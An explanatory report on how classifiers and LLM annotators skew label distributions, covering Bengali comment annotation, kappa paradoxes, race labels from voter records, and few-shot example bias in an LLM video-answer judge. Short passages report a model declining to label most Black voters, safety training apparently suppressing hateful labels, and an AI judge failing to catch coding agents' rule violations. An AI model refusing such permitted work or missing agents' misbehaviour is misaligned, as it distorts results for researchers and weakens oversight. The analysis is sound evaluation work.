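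The published counts set a minimum for the share of hateful and sarcastic comments the models missed. On average, the models gave 32 fewer hateful labels than people did and 21.5 fewer sarcastic ones, so they missed at least 70% of the hateful comments and 61% of the sarcastic ones. The true miss rates are higher if any of the models' Yes labels were wrong.

### Opposite errors in an average

Because the bias ratio averages the models before comparing them with people, one model's surplus can hide another's shortfall. The table shows each model's count as a multiple of the human count:

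| Label | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Grok | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.26 | 2.57 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| National | 0.49 | 1.99 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Neutral | 1.41 | 0.55 | 1.46 | 1.49 | 1.23 |
| Other | 1.47 | 0.58 | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.23 |

Claude labeled more than twice as many comments Negative as people did, and the other three models labeled less than a third as many, so the average across the four models is only slightly below the human count. The averaged sentiment distribution has a total variation distance of 0.14 from the human one, while the individual models' distances range from 0.26 to 0.31. Averaging the models' distances instead of their distributions would have kept these opposite errors from canceling out.

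These counts also contradict the paper's statement that all four models had very similar label distributions on every task. Pramanik and colleagues call Claude the most effective annotator, and its totals are the closest to the human ones for hatefulness and sarcasm. But Gemini's totals are closer than Claude's for topics, and ChatGPT's are closer for sentiment.

The differences between the models matter to anyone who uses the full dataset, because each model labelled a different quarter of it. On the same 500 comments, Claude gave 231 negative labels and Grok gave 19. A researcher who compared Claude's quarter with Grok's could easily mistake a difference between the models for a difference between the comments.

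### Claude's 33 sarcastic comments

Claude marked 33 comments sarcastic and people marked 35, but the two sets could have anywhere from 0 to 33 comments in common. Claude's accuracy would be 86.4% (68 errors) with no overlap and 99.6% (two errors) with full overlap. If Claude had picked 33 comments at random, about two would have been among the 35 that people marked.

Claude's total was still a good estimate of the number of sarcastic comments in this sample, but it may not be a good estimate for samples where sarcasm is more or less common. The match between the totals is not evidence that Claude recognizes sarcasm.

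In the shared 20% of the dataset, when at least one of the four models labeled a comment sarcastic, an average of only 1.01 did. Claude may have identified sarcasm that the others missed, or it may have labeled the wrong comments. Only a comment-by-comment comparison with the human labels could show which.

### Did the instructions cause the skew?

The researchers could not show that the fallback rule caused the skew, because they never ran the same models on the same comments without it. All the models and human annotators received the rule.

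The rule does not always lead models to overuse the fallback labels, since Claude was given the same rule and chose Other and Neutral much less often than people did. The rule may still have affected the other three models, and so may another instruction in the prompt, to "prioritize neutral labeling where appropriate".

Other causes are plausible. The models may understand informal Bengali poorly, and Pramanik and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models less likely to call a comment hateful or sarcastic. The input format may also have mattered, because the models received the comments as a spreadsheet instead of one at a time. In Kumar's Reuters test, the share of yes answers changed substantially with the format of the question.

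For hatefulness and sarcasm, the fallback label is also the most common true label. When the model answers No, it may therefore have been unsure and followed the fallback rule, or confident and wrong. One could separate these explanations by dropping the rule in one run, adding an "Uncertain" label in another, as Pramanik and colleagues plan to do, and making Yes the fallback in a third.

Their claim that the bias carries over to classifiers trained on the labels has a similar gap. Of the 40 classifiers they trained, 18 had an accuracy of 96% and a macro-F1 of 0.49 on sarcasm, the same scores a program that always answers No would get on this dataset. But they trained no classifiers on human labels for comparison, so it is unclear how much of this comes from mistakes in the models' labels and how much from the rarity of sarcasm.

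### Cohen's kappa

Researchers often measure agreement between raters with Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 to allow for agreement by chance:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the share of items on which two raters agree. Pe is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept their own label distribution but assigned labels independently. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for less.

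The textbook chapter *Reliability and measurement error* has an example with two radiologists and 200 x-rays:

| | Second: abnormal | Second: normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: abnormal | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| First: normal | 5 | 190 | 195 |
| Total | 5 | 195 | 200 |

The radiologists agree on 190 x-rays, so Po is 95%. By chance, they would both say "abnormal" for 0.025 × 0.025 of the x-rays and "normal" for 0.975 × 0.975, so Pe is 95.125%. Kappa is therefore (0.95 − 0.95125) / (1 − 0.95125), or about −0.03. The low value is appropriate because the radiologists never agree on which x-rays are abnormal.

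### Fleiss' kappa and the four chatbots

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. Po becomes the share of rater pairs that agree on an item, averaged over all items. To get Pe, one pools all the raters' labels, squares each label's share and adds the squares.

All four models answered No to sarcasm on 96.12% of the shared comments. Nearly all the other comments got one Yes and three Nos, so three of the six pairs of models agreed on each, and the average agreement between pairs was 98.05%. Just under 1% of all the labels were Yes, and raters who marked comments as sarcastic at random at that rate would also agree 98.05% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for this expected agreement, is −0.001.

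The models were similarly unanimous on hatefulness, with all four answering No for 94.98% of comments, but kappa was 0.39. It was higher here because the models often called the same comments hateful. When at least one model called a comment hateful, an average of 1.8 did. Kappa can therefore be well above zero even when one label is very rare.

Pramanik and colleagues warn that a high kappa could be an "agreement illusion" produced by the fallback labels. In their results, however, the illusion appeared in raw agreement, and they could detect it using kappa. But kappa between models does not measure their accuracy. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* that two raters who make the same mistakes can have a high kappa.

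### How prevalence and bias affect kappa

In 1990, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two paradoxes of kappa. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) later used these paradoxes to compare kappa with other measures in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*.

The first paradox is that kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label is much more common than the other. Kowalska and colleagues illustrate it with two vets who judged whether the left eyes of 60 dogs were healthy enough for breeding. Both said yes for 52 eyes and no for one, and they disagreed on seven. They agreed 88% of the time, but kappa was only 0.18. The researchers then changed the answers the vets agreed on to 27 yes and 26 no, and kept the disagreements the same. Agreement was still 88%, but kappa rose to 0.77.

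This sensitivity to prevalence makes kappa values hard to compare across datasets. But the low value for the real data also reflects how little evidence there is that the vets can agree on unhealthy eyes, since they did so only once. The 95% interval for kappa was −0.02 to 0.38.

The second paradox is that kappa can rise when two raters use the labels in different proportions. Suppose they both say yes to 30 of 100 comments, both say no to another 30, and disagree on 40. If the disagreements split evenly, each rater says yes 50 times, the expected agreement is 50%, and kappa is 0.20. If the same rater says yes in all 40 disagreements, that rater says yes 70 times and the other 30 times. The expected agreement falls to 42% and kappa rises to 0.31, even though their label distributions now differ by 40 points instead of zero.

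In 1993, Ted Byrt and colleagues separated the two effects. Let a be the number of items to which both raters say yes, d the number to which both say no, and b and c the two kinds of disagreement. The prevalence index, PI, is (a − d) / n, and the bias index, BI, is (b − c) / n. If one of the raters is the source of the true labels, the bias index is the distribution gap. Then

κ = (2Po − 1 − PI² + BI²) / (1 − PI² + BI²).

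For a given level of imperfect agreement, a larger prevalence index lowers kappa and a larger bias index raises it.

A distribution gap also limits how high kappa can go. *The disagreeable behaviour of the kappa statistic* (Flight and Julious, 2015) recommends considering the highest kappa that the raters' totals allow. ChatGPT labelled 9 comments hateful and the human annotators labelled 46, so its kappa with them could not exceed 0.31, even if all nine labels were correct. Claude labelled 26 hateful, which would allow a kappa of up to 0.70.

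### PABAK and AC1

Byrt and colleagues also proposed the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), the value kappa would have if both indices were zero. It equals 2Po − 1, so it contains no more information than the raw agreement, Po.

In *Measuring agreement of administrative data with chart data*, Chen, Faris and colleagues (2009) show how misleading PABAK can be. They compared diagnosis codes for 4,008 hospital stays with reviewers' readings of the full medical charts. The reviewers found weight loss in 3.74% of the charts, but the codes recorded it for only 0.85%, partly because staff were not supposed to code it under the coding guidelines. PABAK was 0.93 although the codes missed most of the cases.

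Kilem Gwet's AC1 uses kappa's formula with a different Pe, the agreement expected by chance. For two labels, AC1's Pe is 2π(1 − π), where π is the raters' average share of yes labels. It is small when yes is rare, so AC1 stays close to raw agreement.

Some recent studies of AI raters have switched to these measures. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) uses AC1 because kappa "collapses under class imbalance", and *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) replaces kappa with raw agreement, PABAK and AC1. The table shows what such a switch can conceal. Its last column is the raters' agreement on the rare label alone:

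| Rare label | Raw agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 | Agreement on the rare label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal x-ray | 95% | −0.03 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0% |
| Eye unfit for breeding | 88% | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 22% |
| Weight loss | 96% | 0.19 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 21% |
| Sarcasm, four chatbots | 98% | −0.001 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1% |

Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend another alternative, Bangdiwala's B-statistic. They found it more stable than kappa, but it is also 0.95 for the x-rays.

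The prevalence paradox can also be used to excuse a poor rater. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), AI judges decided whether coding agents had broken various rules. Gemini-3-Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on one rule, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two rules that agents rarely broke. The paper attributes the negative values largely to the rarity of violations, which lets a few disagreements lower kappa "despite high raw concordance". But kappa is negative only when a × d is smaller than b × c. If d is large and there are only a few disagreements, a must be zero or very close to it. The judge and the annotators therefore probably didn't agree on any violation, which is a serious problem if the judge's job is to find them.

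### Agreement by class

The last column of the table shows a measure that Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed to remedy the paradoxes. Agreement on yes is 2a / (2a + b + c), and agreement on no is 2d / (2d + b + c). The vets had 94% agreement on healthy eyes and 22% on unhealthy ones. For hateful comments, ChatGPT's agreement with people on Yes could be at most 18 / 55, or 33%, because it used the label so rarely.

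These measures do not correct for chance, so raters who label at random will agree more on common labels than on rare ones. Pramanik and colleagues found a strong correlation between how common a label was and how well the models agreed on it, but random labelling would also produce that correlation. The agreement figure for a rare label may depend on very few items, such as eight eyes in the vets' case, and it doesn't show which rater used the label more often.

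Collot and colleagues object to agreement coefficients more generally, arguing that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the true labels are known. They prefer balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Their argument is stronger for exam answers than for sarcasm, where the "true" label is a human judgment.

Chen and colleagues advise researchers to publish all four cells of the table along with any coefficients, so that readers can calculate whichever measures they need. Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999), in *Beyond kappa*, recommend looking first at the raters' label distributions. For the Bengali comments, these distributions show that Claude assigned too many negative labels and the other models too few, which the averages hide. The four cells comparing each model with the human annotators would also show how many of Claude's 33 sarcastic labels were right.

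## Voter records: skewed labels from well-calibrated probabilities

A classifier can underuse a rare label even when its probabilities are well calibrated and it has no instruction to fall back on a common one. The usual cause is the top-class (or argmax) rule, which gives each item its most probable class. If a classifier correctly gives each of 1,000 items a 30% chance of being positive, the rule labels all of them negative, although about 300 are positive.

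Each label is still the best guess for its item, and about 70% of the labels will be correct. They are misleading only when someone counts them to estimate each class's share.

### How names and addresses become probabilities

Campaigns and researchers in the United States often want to know the race or ethnicity of registered voters, which many states do not record. They usually estimate it from surnames and addresses with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). As Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, explain, it combines two sets of census figures: how common a surname is within each group, and each group's share of the local population. For each voter, the probability of belonging to a group is proportional to

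(share of the group with that surname) × (group's share of the neighbourhood).

Suppose 0.2% of Black people and 0.1% of White people have a certain surname, and a voter with that name lives in a neighbourhood that is 30% Black and 70% White. Multiplying each group's surname rate by its share of the neighbourhood gives 0.06% and 0.07%, so the probability that the voter is Black is 0.06 / 0.13, or 46%. The top-class rule labels everyone in the neighbourhood with this surname White, though nearly half of them are Black.

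The formula assumes that, within a group, surnames do not depend on where people live. The Census Bureau publishes surname figures only for names that appear at least 100 times, so for rarer names the estimate depends on the neighbourhood alone.

### The size of the undercount

Dong, Schein and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing discretization-induced bias in demographic prediction*, examined a file of 261.5 million voters from TargetSmart, a company whose data many campaigns use. For each voter, the file has a probability for each of five groups and a single label, which is almost always the top class. In North Carolina, the researchers could compare both with the race that 6.4 million voters had reported when they registered:

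| | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Native American | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters' own answers | 22.7% | 3.5% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 71.4% |
| Average probability | 19.0% | 3.5% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 74.4% |
| Top-class labels | 16.3% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 78.9% |

The labels undercounted the state's Black voters by 28%, or more than 400,000 people. Their estimated share of all voters was 6.4 percentage points too low.

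The middle row separates the error in the company's probabilities from the error added by the top-class rule. The probabilities were too low for Black voters, which accounts for about 16 points of the 28% shortfall, and the top-class rule accounts for the other 12. For Asian voters, the probabilities overstated their number by 11%, but the top-class rule turned that into a 20% shortfall.

Dong and colleagues' *Supplementary Material* has a better test of the rule than the company's file, whose probabilities were not well calibrated. It uses public data on 4.2 million North Carolina voters and a version of BISG whose probabilities were about right for Black and White voters. The top-class labels still undercounted Black voters and overcounted White ones. The total variation distance between the distribution of these labels and the true distribution was 0.105, compared with 0.03 for the average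 probabilities.

Nationwide, Dong and colleagues had to compare the labels with the average probabilities instead of the true shares. The labels gave a lower share of voters of color than the probabilities did in 48 of the 50 states, and the difference tended to be larger where the White majority was larger. The exceptions were Hawaii, where the most common group is Asian and the rule therefore favours Asian voters, and New Mexico, the only state where the rule lowered the share of the most common group.

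Chasalow and colleagues found a similar pattern in Florida using standard BISG. The top-class labels overstated the White share by 5.8 points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging the probabilities instead understated the White share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8.

### What happens when people use the labels

The undercount is worst in places that are already mostly White. BISG gives a Black voter there a lower probability of being Black than it gives a voter with the same surname in a mostly Black area, and the top-class rule often then labels the Black voter as another race. Dong and colleagues point out that these may be the places where Black residents face the most discrimination, so an audit that relies on the labels could miss the people it is meant to protect.

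The labels can also create false trends. The supplement extends an analysis by Lisa Argyle and Michael Barber of how turnout varies with neighbourhood income. They divided the number of people labelled Black who voted by the known number of Black citizens of voting age. A Black voter with the wrong label drops out of the first number but not the second. With top-class labels from BISG, Black turnout appeared to fall steadily to below 10% as neighbourhoods got richer.

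Argyle and Barber reduced this error with a more accurate model, but the model still assigned each voter to the most probable race. Dong and colleagues trained a similar model and used its probabilities directly, counting a voter with a 60% probability of being Black as 0.6 of a Black voter. Their results almost exactly matched those from self-reported race.

### Why calibration does not prevent the skew

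Dong and colleagues' first theorem explains how a calibrated model can produce skewed labels, and limits how large the skew can be.

1. Calibration makes the average probability of each class equal its true share, apart from chance variation.
2. The top-class rule replaces each probability with a one or a zero. Let q be an item's probability of the class in question. If the item gets that label, it adds 1 − q more to the count than its probability would. If it gets another label, it adds q less. The resulting gap is

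   [sum of (1 − q) over items with the label − sum of q over the other items] / n.

Calibration does not make these two sums equal.
3. The model's predictive error, which is the average probability it gives to wrong classes, limits the gap. For an item with a 30% chance of being positive, this error is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.42. The theorem states that no class can have a surplus larger than the average predictive error.

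Dong and colleagues prove the third step by gradually transforming any dataset into the worst possible case, but there is a shorter argument. Let m be an item's highest probability. Labelling the item with its most probable class adds 1 − m to that class's surplus, so no class's surplus can exceed the average of 1 − m over all items. For a calibrated model, the average predictive error equals the average of one minus the sum of an item's squared probabilities. That sum is at most m, because the probabilities add up to one and none is larger than m. The average of 1 − m is therefore at most the average predictive error, and so is every class's surplus.

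In the opening example, the surplus of negatives is 30 points and the predictive error is 0.42. The surplus can reach the theorem's limit when classes tie. If two classes are equally likely for every item and all ties go to the same class, that class has a surplus of 50 points and the predictive error is 0.5.

When every probability is right, the average of 1 − m is also the expected error rate of the labels. The shorter argument therefore gives the bound from the start of this report, that a gap cannot exceed the error rate. This bound is at least as tight as the theorem's. The same reasoning limits shortfalls, because a class that does not get the label has a probability of at most 1 − m. The supplement gives a looser limit for shortfalls when there are more than two classes, along with a conjecture that a tighter one exists.

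The skew is largest when a model has no information about individual items, because it then gives them all the most common label. It disappears when the model is certain and correct about every item. It can also disappear when errors cancel. For example, if half the items have a 30% chance of being positive and half have a 70% chance, the average probability and the share of items the model labels positive are both 50%.

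### Four alternatives to the top class

The simplest alternative is to sum the probabilities and assign no labels. In the opening example this gives a total of 300 positives.

If each item needs a label, one option is sampling, which labels each item positive with its predicted probability. Another is to move the threshold for a positive label away from 50%. The last is joint assignment, which labels all the items together, using the most probable set of labels that has the desired totals.

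These rules are easier to compare when the items differ in their chance of being positive. In the second example below, 300 items have a 45% chance, 400 have a 30% chance and 300 have a 15% chance, so the average is still 30%.

| Rule | Positives, all items at 30% | Expected accuracy | Positives, mixed items | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top class | 0 | 70% | 0 | 70% |
| Summed probabilities | 300 | no labels | 300 | no labels |
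| Sampling | about 300 | 58% | about 300 | 60.7% |
| Threshold at 40% | 0 | 70% | 300 | 67% |
| Joint assignment | 300 | 58% | 300 | 67% |

When all the items are alike, matching the correct total lowers accuracy by 12 points, because any choice of 300 positives is a guess. No threshold can produce that total, since a threshold would label either all the items positive or none of them. With mixed items, joint assignment picks the 300 with the highest probabilities and lowers accuracy by only three points. Sampling lowers it more because it also labels some of the least likely items positive.

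With two classes and no ties, joint assignment is the same as choosing the right threshold for the batch. *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (Tasche, 2016) shows that among all rules that label the same share of items positive, a threshold on the true probability makes the fewest errors.

But a threshold that gives the right total for one batch may give the wrong total for the next. Suppose a new batch has 600 items with a predicted probability of 45% and 400 with 30%. The expected share of positives is 39%, but the 40% threshold labels 60% of the items positive. Tasche concludes that counting labels without a correction works only if the share of positives hardly changes between datasets.

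### The cost in North Carolina

With five groups, joint assignment becomes an optimization problem. Dong and colleagues maximize

γ × (average probability of the assigned labels) − (1 − γ) × (sum of the absolute gaps),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much accuracy matters compared with the totals. At γ = 1 the solution is the top-class rule. As γ approaches 0, the labels match the target totals as closely as possible and are as accurate as that allows. The targets can be the average probabilities, which need no extra data, or known totals from a source such as a census.

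| Rule | Accuracy | Distance from true distribution | Black share (true share 22.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top class | 84.4% | 0.075 | 16.3% |
| Sampling | 77.6% | 0.037 | 19.0% |
| Joint, matching average probabilities | 84.1% | 0.037 | 19.0% |
| Joint, matching true totals | 84.1% | 0.000 | 22.7% |
| Label only if probability is at least 80% | 92.8% | 0.176 | 8.0% |

The distances are total variation distances. Joint assignment halved the distance and lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. Accuracy fell more in the public data with better-calibrated probabilities, from 77.4% to 75.1%.

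Matching the average probabilities can also move the predicted distribution further from the true one. A second version of BISG in the supplement gave White voters probabilities that were too low, while the top-class rule raised the predicted White share, so the two errors partly cancelled. Joint assignment removed only the second error, and the distance from the true distribution rose from 0.027 to 0.059. The average probabilities are therefore worth checking against a sample with known labels before they are used as targets.

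Dong and colleagues also prove that, with ideal probabilities, some joint rule can improve on any rule that labels items one at a time, except the top-class rule. For thresholds, their proof relies on datasets in which every item's probability falls between the threshold and 50%, which is extremely unlikely in a large file. Their experiment suggests that the advantage is small in practice. They trained a simple model to imitate joint assignment on about 10,000 voters and then used it to label the rest one by one. Its accuracy and distance from the true distribution matched those in the third row of the table.

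The common practice in the last row makes the skew worse. It leaves 32% of voters unlabelled and is very accurate on the rest, but the voters it labels are disproportionately White. A language model that declines to answer can have a similar effect. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 for the race of 19,998 North Carolina voters. It gave a usable label for about half of them. Among voters in the four main groups, 89% of its labels were correct, but it left 75% of Black voters unlabelled, compared with 18% of Hispanic voters. Its labels implied that 10% of the sample was Black, when the true share was a quarter.

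### Right totals, wrong differences

Summed probabilities give good totals, but they can badly understate differences between groups. Suppose 73% of Black voters and 20% of White voters are registered Democrats, roughly as in Pipal and colleagues' sample. Suppose also that half of all voters have surnames whose bearers are 80% Black and 20% White, and the other half have surnames with the reverse proportions. If party does not depend on surname within each racial group, 62.4% of the first half and 30.6% of the second are Democrats.

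The top-class rule labels the first half Black and the second half White, so the measured difference is 32 points instead of 53. Chasalow and colleagues derive the general formula for one place with two groups. The measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by one minus the sum of the error rates among people given each label. Here that multiplier is 1 − (0.2 + 0.2), or 0.6.

Using the probabilities as weights is even worse in this case. Each voter counts partly toward both groups, which brings the estimates to 56% and 37%, only 19 points apart. Yet both methods correctly put the Black share at 50%.

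Pipal and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. Top-class labels from various tools understated the difference in Democratic registration by 36% to 65%, and weighting by probabilities understated it by 58% to 81%. One tool's probabilities gave a Black share within 0.3 percentage points of the true share but understated the registration difference by 61%.

A better method assumes that surname and party are unrelated within each racial group. In the example, let a and b be the shares of Democrats among Black and White voters. Then 0.8a + 0.2b = 0.624 and 0.2a + 0.8b = 0.306, and solving these equations recovers 73% and 20%. The BIRDiE method applies a more general version of this assumption within each place, and estimates race and outcome together. In Pipal and colleagues' main tests, its estimate came within three points of the true 53-point difference. The estimate could be wrong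 if, for example, Black voters with distinctive surnames voted differently from other Black voters in the same area.

### Choosing a rule

The top-class rule is still the right one for decisions about single items when all errors are equally serious. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) note in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* that decision theory fully justifies the rule if the probabilities are calibrated. Joint assignment gives some items a less probable label to make the totals correct, so it doesn't suit someone who needs the best guess about one voter.

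Moving the threshold makes sense when one kind of error is worse than the other. If a false positive does four times as much harm as a false negative, the best threshold is 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%. This minimizes the expected harm, but the resulting labels are not meant to be counted.

Summing the probabilities is the best way to estimate a total, since it needs no labels. Joint assignment suits a data vendor whose customers will use the same labels to contact individual voters and to count groups. The vendor should match totals within each county as well as statewide, because otherwise most of the minority labels may go to voters in areas where those groups are concentrated. In North Carolina, county-level matching lowered accuracy to 83.4%.

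Sampling is the least accurate way to label individuals, but it preserves proportions even in subgroups that nobody matched in advance. Dong and colleagues give the example of Black people who drive a particular type of car. If the probabilities are right for drivers of that car, sampling labels the right share of them Black on average, whereas joint assignment guarantees only the totals it was given.

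## Video question answering: a judge that follows the balance of its examples

Prompts for language models often include a few worked examples of the task. The mix of labels in those examples can change how often the model gives each label. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested this on a rater that grades answers to questions about videos.

In this set-up, LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B receives frames from a video and answers a question about it. A second model, Llama-3.1-8B, judges the answer by comparing it with a reference answer, without access to the video. It outputs Yes (accept) or No (reject), whichever it gives the higher probability. The video model's reported accuracy is the share of Yes verdicts.

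The prompt contained four worked examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a generated answer and a verdict. Ahmad and colleagues compared four sets of examples with different numbers of Yes verdicts. They used the datasets NExT-QA, whose reference answers are often phrases, and MSVD-QA, whose answers are mostly single words.

Two people graded the same answers for 200 questions from each dataset, without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with each other on 85% of the NExT-QA answers and 86% of the MSVD-QA answers, and a Claude model decided the rest. The video model also received the worked examples, but it gave identical answers to these questions with every set of examples, so only the judge's verdicts could change.

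| Dataset | Yes verdicts in the examples | Judge accepts | People accept | False accepts | False rejects | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 30 | 68.5% |
| | 2 of 4, set A | 55.5% | 56.5% | 40 | 42 | 59.0% |
| | 2 of 4, set B | 55.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 36 | 65.5% |
| | 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 56.5% | 66 | 7 | 63.5% |
| MSVD-QA | 1 of 4 | 64.0% | 63.5% | 31 | 30 | 69.5% |
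| | 2 of 4, set A | 61.5% | 63.5% | 35 | 39 | 63.0% |
| | 2 of 4, set B | 66.0% | 63.5% | 32 | 27 | 70.5% |
| | 3 of 4 | 83.0% | 63.5% | 52 | 13 | 67.5% |

With three Yes examples, the judge accepted 76% of the NExT-QA answers that people had rejected, compared with 38% when it had one Yes example. The skewed set's distribution gap on NExT-QA is 29.5 points, with a 95% interval of about 22 to 37, so chance cannot explain it.

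The same thing happened on the full NExT-QA test set, where the judge accepted 82% of answers with the skewed examples and an average of 55% with the other three sets. Someone who took these rates for accuracy would think the video model had improved by 27 percentage points.

### Why agreement misses the skew

On NExT-QA, the skewed judge agrees with people on 63.5% of the answers, and the judge with balanced set A agrees on 59%. Ranking the two by accuracy would therefore favour the skewed judge, even though its acceptance rate is off by 29.5 points and the other judge's is off by one point. Set A's judge makes more errors, 82 against 73, but 80 of them are wrong acceptances and wrong rejections that cancel out in the acceptance rate.

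Cohen's kappa does not help either. Ahmad and colleagues write that the skewed judge's kappa is no better than the balanced sets', but on NExT-QA it is 0.19, higher than set A's 0.17. The other two judges are more accurate than the skewed one, but with only 200 answers, a difference of 4.5 points could be due to chance.

None of these judges is good. A program that accepted every answer would agree with people on 63.5% of the MSVD-QA answers, slightly more than the judge with set A did.

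Set A's close match on NExT-QA also depends on how many of the answers are right. If people accepted 90% of a better video model's answers, and each judge kept the same sensitivity and specificity, then by the formula for the measured share, set A's judge would accept only 61% of the answers and the skewed judge would accept 92%. The skewed judge's estimate would be much closer to the true share.

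### What the experiment leaves open

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that skewed examples can inflate a judge's scores but not lower them, at least within the range they tested. The evidence that skewed examples don't lower scores is weak, because they tested only one set with mostly No verdicts and did not try four No examples. The gap for that one set on NExT-QA was +1.5 points, with a 95% interval of about −6 to +9. This interval rules out a fall as large as the rise from the Yes examples, but not a small one.

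The set with three Yes verdicts also had a different mix of questions, with two about the order of events and one about causes, while the other sets had one about order and two about causes. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this cannot matter much because the reported accuracy differs by only about nine points between types of question. But that difference was measured on the questions the judge grades, not the ones in its examples.

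The choice of example can matter a great deal. In a separate test with a single worked example, the acceptance rate on NExT-QA ranged from 53% to 71% across five draws. The rate without an example was 55%, so a researcher who tried only the best draw would have reported a gain of 16 points. The average gain over all five draws was 5.9 points, not statistically significant. The video model's answers may have contributed to these differences, since the researchers did not hold them fixed in this test.

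This test gives some evidence that the verdicts themselves affect the judge's acceptance rate. Two of the examples with a Yes verdict produced higher acceptance rates than two with a No verdict, by an average of five points on NExT-QA and seven on MSVD-QA. A cleaner test would keep the same four questions and change only the generated answers, so that the correct verdicts changed.

The cause of the asymmetry is also uncertain. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans toward Yes, so Yes examples add to the lean while No examples must first cancel it. But with balanced examples, the judge's acceptance rate was below the human rate in three of four cases. They did not record the judge's probabilities of Yes and No, which would have tested the idea more directly. They also used only one judge, a small model from 2024, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in current models.

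### Label bias in GPT-3

A preference for certain labels whatever the item says is called label bias, and researchers knew about it well before language models became common judges. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found that simply reordering four examples of movie reviews could change the accuracy of a small version of GPT-3 from 54% to 93%. They identified three causes:

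- Majority-label bias favours labels that appear often in the examples. In a test of factual questions, half of the model's answers repeated one of the four example answers, although only a quarter should have.
- Recency bias favours labels near the end of the prompt. When three of four reviews were positive but the last was negative, the model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative.
- Common-token bias favours words that were frequent in the training data. On a dataset with equally common topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

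Recency could also explain the video judge's skew. Ahmad and colleagues kept the order of examples fixed within each set, but the sets necessarily had different sequences of Yes and No. They did not test whether moving the skewed set's single No example would change the result.

Balanced examples do not guarantee balanced predictions. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, tested five models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on balanced data. With eight balanced examples and the labels "yes" and "no", Llama-3-8B, which is closely related to the video judge, answered "yes" almost every time. When the labels were "circle" and "square", all five models nearly always chose "circle". Such a model gets about 50% accuracy on balanced data, as random guessing would.

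### Measuring label bias

*Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) sorts label biases into three kinds by their source. Vanilla-label bias comes from the label names, context-label bias from the prompt (including the choice and order of examples), and domain-label bias from the vocabulary of the texts being classified. Given random English words, the model GPT-J favored neither "hate" nor "neutral". When the random words came from a set of tweets, it gave "hate" a probability of 95%, although nearly half the tweets were not hateful.

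They measure domain-label bias as the total variation distance between the label probabilities for the two kinds of random text. Here it is (0.45 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.45.

Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, proposed two measures that use real items. The first, BiasScore, averages the model's label probabilities within each true class, averages the class results with equal weight, and takes the total variation distance between that average and a uniform distribution. The equal weights keep a label's frequency in the data from being counted as model bias.

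Their other measure, the relative standard deviation (RSD), is the standard deviation of the classes' accuracies around the overall accuracy, divided by the overall accuracy. It can be computed for the video judge on NExT-QA. With the skewed examples, the judge is right on 94% of the answers people accepted and 24% of those they rejected, so

RSD = √{½ × [(0.938 − 0.635)² + (0.241 − 0.635)²]} / 0.635 = 0.55.

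RSD is 0.08 with balanced set A. Unlike accuracy and kappa, it clearly distinguishes the two judges. But like COBias, it does not measure the size of the gap between the predicted and true label distributions.

A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it always assigns a probability of 55% to "yes" and 45% to "no", its BiasScore is only 0.05, but it labels everything "yes". Reif and Schwartz found that, across 279 tasks, training Llama-2 models to follow instructions lowered their RSD but often raised their BiasScore.

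They also varied the balance of eight examples on 197 two-class tasks. Bias barely rose until more than 75% of the examples had the same label, whereas the video judge's acceptance rate jumped at 75%. The results may differ because averages over many tasks can hide large effects on a few. The number of examples may also matter, because at 75% a set of four has only one example of the other label, while a set of eight has two.

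### Three corrections

Researchers call the usual corrections for label bias "calibration", which is a third meaning of the word in this report. These methods estimate the model's general preference for each label and remove it from individual predictions. They need access to the label probabilities.

Zhao and colleagues' contextual calibration works as follows:

1. Keep the prompt and its examples, but replace the item with a text that has no content, such as "N/A".
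2. Record the probability of each label. Zhao and colleagues average over three such texts.
3. For each real item, divide each label's probability by the recorded one, and choose the label with the largest result.

With one prompt for movie reviews, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. If it gives a real review 58%, dividing each label's probability by its probability for "N/A" gives 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94 for positive and 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10 for negative, so the label changes to negative. With two labels, this is the same as raising the cut-off for "positive" from 50% to 61.8%.

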